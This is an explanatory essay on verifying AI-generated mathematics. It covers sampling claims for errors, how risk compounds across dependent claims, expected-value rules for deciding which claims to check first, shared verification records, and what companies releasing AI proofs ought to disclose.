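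A random sample of 300 claims from the whole collection would include only about nine from the bad group and would miss all ten errors 38% of the time. A random sample of 30 claims from the bad group alone would miss all ten only 2% of the time.

Checkers who don't know which group of claims is unreliable can divide the collection by subject and check some claims from each. Checking 30 claims in each of ten subjects would take 300 checks. If all 30 claims in a subject were correct, that would only put an upper bound of about 9.5% on the subject's error rate. But if one claim in ten in a subject were false, the checkers would very probably find an error and could then concentrate on that subject.

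For AI-written proofs, checkers could group claims by model, problem difficulty, or whether a formal proof exists, as well as by subject. Aletheia's results on exercises and on open problems were so different that an average of the two would not accurately describe either.

### Claims that rest on other claims

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a result depends on many unchecked claims. If a theorem depends on 100 claims from a source as accurate as Ramanujan, each with an independent 99.7% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.997^100, or about 74%.

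Even a low error rate matters when a theorem depends on many papers. MathArena reported a major error in 5.9% of the earlier arXiv papers it examined. If a theorem rests on ten papers, each with an independent 94% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 54%. Confirming one of them raises this only to 57%, and getting above 90% would require confirming nine.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is often false. For example, OpenAI removed three papers from its October release over a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026). Without the assumption, the probabilities can fall anywhere in a wide range:

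| What the theorem rests on | If errors never coincide | If errors are independent | If all the claims stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims, each 99.7% likely | 70% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Ten claims, each 94% likely | 40% | 54% | 94% |

When many claims depend on the same lemma, checking that lemma can remove most of the risk at once. But if the lemma is false, many of those claims may fail.

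A theorem can still be true if its proof relies on a false claim, because it may have another proof. The percentages are therefore the chances that all the claims the existing proof relies on are true, not that the theorem is true.

### What to check first

How urgently a claim needs checking depends on the chance that it is false, the hours of work that would be wasted if it were, and the hours needed to check it. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the average number of hours saved per hour of checking.

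Consider four invented claims:

- **A** is an exact formula that agrees with numerical calculations and that many later papers use.
- **B** states that the error in an approximation stays small for all large numbers.
- **C** is an AI-written proof of a well-known conjecture, with no formal version.
- **D** has a formal proof that Lean has accepted, but nobody has compared the statement with the original question.

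| Claim | Chance of error | Work wasted if false | Time to check | Hours saved per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 3 |
| B | 10% | 1,000 hours | 20 hours | 5 |
| C | 70% | 200 hours | 100 hours | 1.4 |
| D | 5% | 800 hours | 4 hours | 10 |

The best order is D, B, A, C. C is the most likely to be false, but it comes last because it is slow to check and little depends on it. The most work depends on A, but A is almost certainly true. Checking D, B and A takes 34 hours and saves 170 hours on average, while checking C alone takes 100 hours and saves 140.

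A quick partial check can change which claims should be checked first. Suppose a five-hour search for mistakes would expose 60% of the errors in proofs like C and never reject a correct proof. It would save an average of 84 hours, or about 17 for each hour spent, so it should be done first. If the search finds no mistake in C, the chance that C contains an error falls from 70% to 48%. A full check would then save about 97 hours but take 100, so it would no longer be worth doing for this purpose.

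*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI filter for use before expert review. One step proposes possible errors, and another checks whether they are real. The filter is meant to remove invalid solutions while rejecting as few valid ones as possible, so that experts can spend their time on the rest.

The calculation so far covers only the harm from using false claims. Checking is also valuable when a claim is true but people are afraid to use it. If confirming C would save other mathematicians 1,000 hours, its 30% chance of being true adds 300 hours to the expected benefit. On the original figures, a full check would save 4.4 hours per hour of checking, and C would move ahead of A.

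Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. If the chance of error in D were 3% instead of 5%, D would still come first. The estimates also need updating as people start to use a claim. A theorem that nobody cites can wait, but it may become urgent if ten new papers depend on it.

### How to label and use unchecked results

Acuaviva and Acuaviva want any public collection of AI-generated attempts to label unverified material unmistakably and to record corrections. In the notes to its October release, OpenAI gave a general warning that the extent of checking varied and that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. But a reader who wants to use a particular lemma needs to know that lemma's status.

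A single label for a whole paper is often too crude. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a shared record of the checks done on a paper. In its hypothetical example, one researcher checks the key lemma, another runs the code, and a reading group finds a faulty comparison. If these checks stay in private notes and scattered posts, later readers have to repeat them or rely on the author's reputation.

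An entry in a shared record could look like this:

| Part of the paper | What someone checked | Who checked it | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | The formal proof, but not the meaning of the statement | Lean and a second kernel | Version 2, 8 October |
| Lemma 4 | The whole written argument | A named specialist | Version 2, 12 October |
| Theorem 2 | Nothing | Nobody | – |

If the author changes Lemma 4 in version 3, the specialist's approval no longer applies to the lemma. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated university teaching materials, similarly warns that people may keep trusting a "verified" label after checking has become cursory or a model update has changed the output. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

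Mathematicians can safely use an unchecked result if they state it as a condition, as in "if Theorem 2 of that paper is true, then the following holds". Number theorists did this for decades with the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 removed the condition from theorems that had assumed only the hypothesis.

When a result depends on an unchecked claim, later papers that use the result should restate that condition. Otherwise, a reader who sees only the last paper may mistake a conditional result for an established one. A public list of which results depend on which claims would also make it easier to find the affected results if a claim turned out to be false.

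### What a source should disclose

The most important number is the denominator. Without it, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate or estimate how many experts it will take to check the results. They want anyone who announces machine-made discoveries to report:

- how many problems the system attempted and how many it abandoned;
- how people or programs selected the problems;
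- the total computing cost, including failures;
- how many hours people spent on formalising the proofs and reviewing the statements;
- who reviewed the statements, and their qualifications;
- which definitions do not come from a reviewed library.

OpenAI left this number out in August but gave it in October, when it was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). To calculate an error rate, readers would also need to know how many answers the model presented as complete proofs.

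If the model had offered 380 proofs and the company had rejected eight before releasing 372, the model would have been fairly reliable by the company's own checks. If it had offered 2,000 and the company had rejected 1,628, readers would have to rely much more on the company's filter. The model would have attempted 4,000 problems in either case.

Sources should also identify the exact model, describe every check they made before release, and keep withdrawn proofs on the public record. Removing them would make the collection look more accurate than it was.

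Disclosure cannot fully replace access to the model, because outsiders with access could test it on problems of their own choosing. According to 王, OpenAI's mathematical advisers warned that research with closed models could let company laboratories get ahead and cut other mathematicians off from their own subject.

### Unchecked claims as guides to research

An unchecked claim can be useful long before it is safe to build on. Kallel and El Louadi recommend treating an AI system as a source of hypotheses. Kontorovich would not rely on unchecked AI theorems, but he thinks they are worth searching for ideas, new methods and unexpected connections. Even a false claim can help. Ramanujan's nearest-integer formula was wrong, but it led to his work with Hardy on partitions.

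A claim used only to decide what to try first does not need to be nearly as reliable as one that other results will depend on. Suppose a mathematician wants to settle a conjecture that seems equally likely to be true or false. Trying to prove it takes 100 hours, as does trying to refute it, and the attempt in the right direction will succeed. Without guidance, the work takes 150 hours on average, because half of the time the mathematician has to try both. If an AI system's unchecked answer is right 70% of the time, starting with that answer reduces the average to 130 hours. A 70% chance of being right would be far too low for a theorem that other people planned to use.

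The saving is modest because the mathematician still has to prove or refute the conjecture. An outline of a proof might save much more time, but it could waste time if it contained a subtle error. Reading outlines also takes time, and a source that produces hundreds of them can use up all the time it was supposed to save. Acuaviva and Acuaviva therefore want mathematicians to turn selected outputs into mathematics that others can check and teach, instead of accumulating more claims.

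Publishing early can also prevent wasted work. 王 reports that Kevin Buzzard supported OpenAI's decision to release its October results before people had checked them because he thinks it wasteful for people to go on working on theorems that already have proofs. This is a good argument for releasing the results with complete formal proofs, but it is weaker for the others because those theorems may not have been proved.

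Levent Alpöge of Anthropic expected some mathematicians to end their projects early because of the release. If they stop because of a proof that later fails, the problem stays open and the people best placed to solve it may be working on other things. Something similar happened after the premature 1983 announcement of the classification of finite simple groups.
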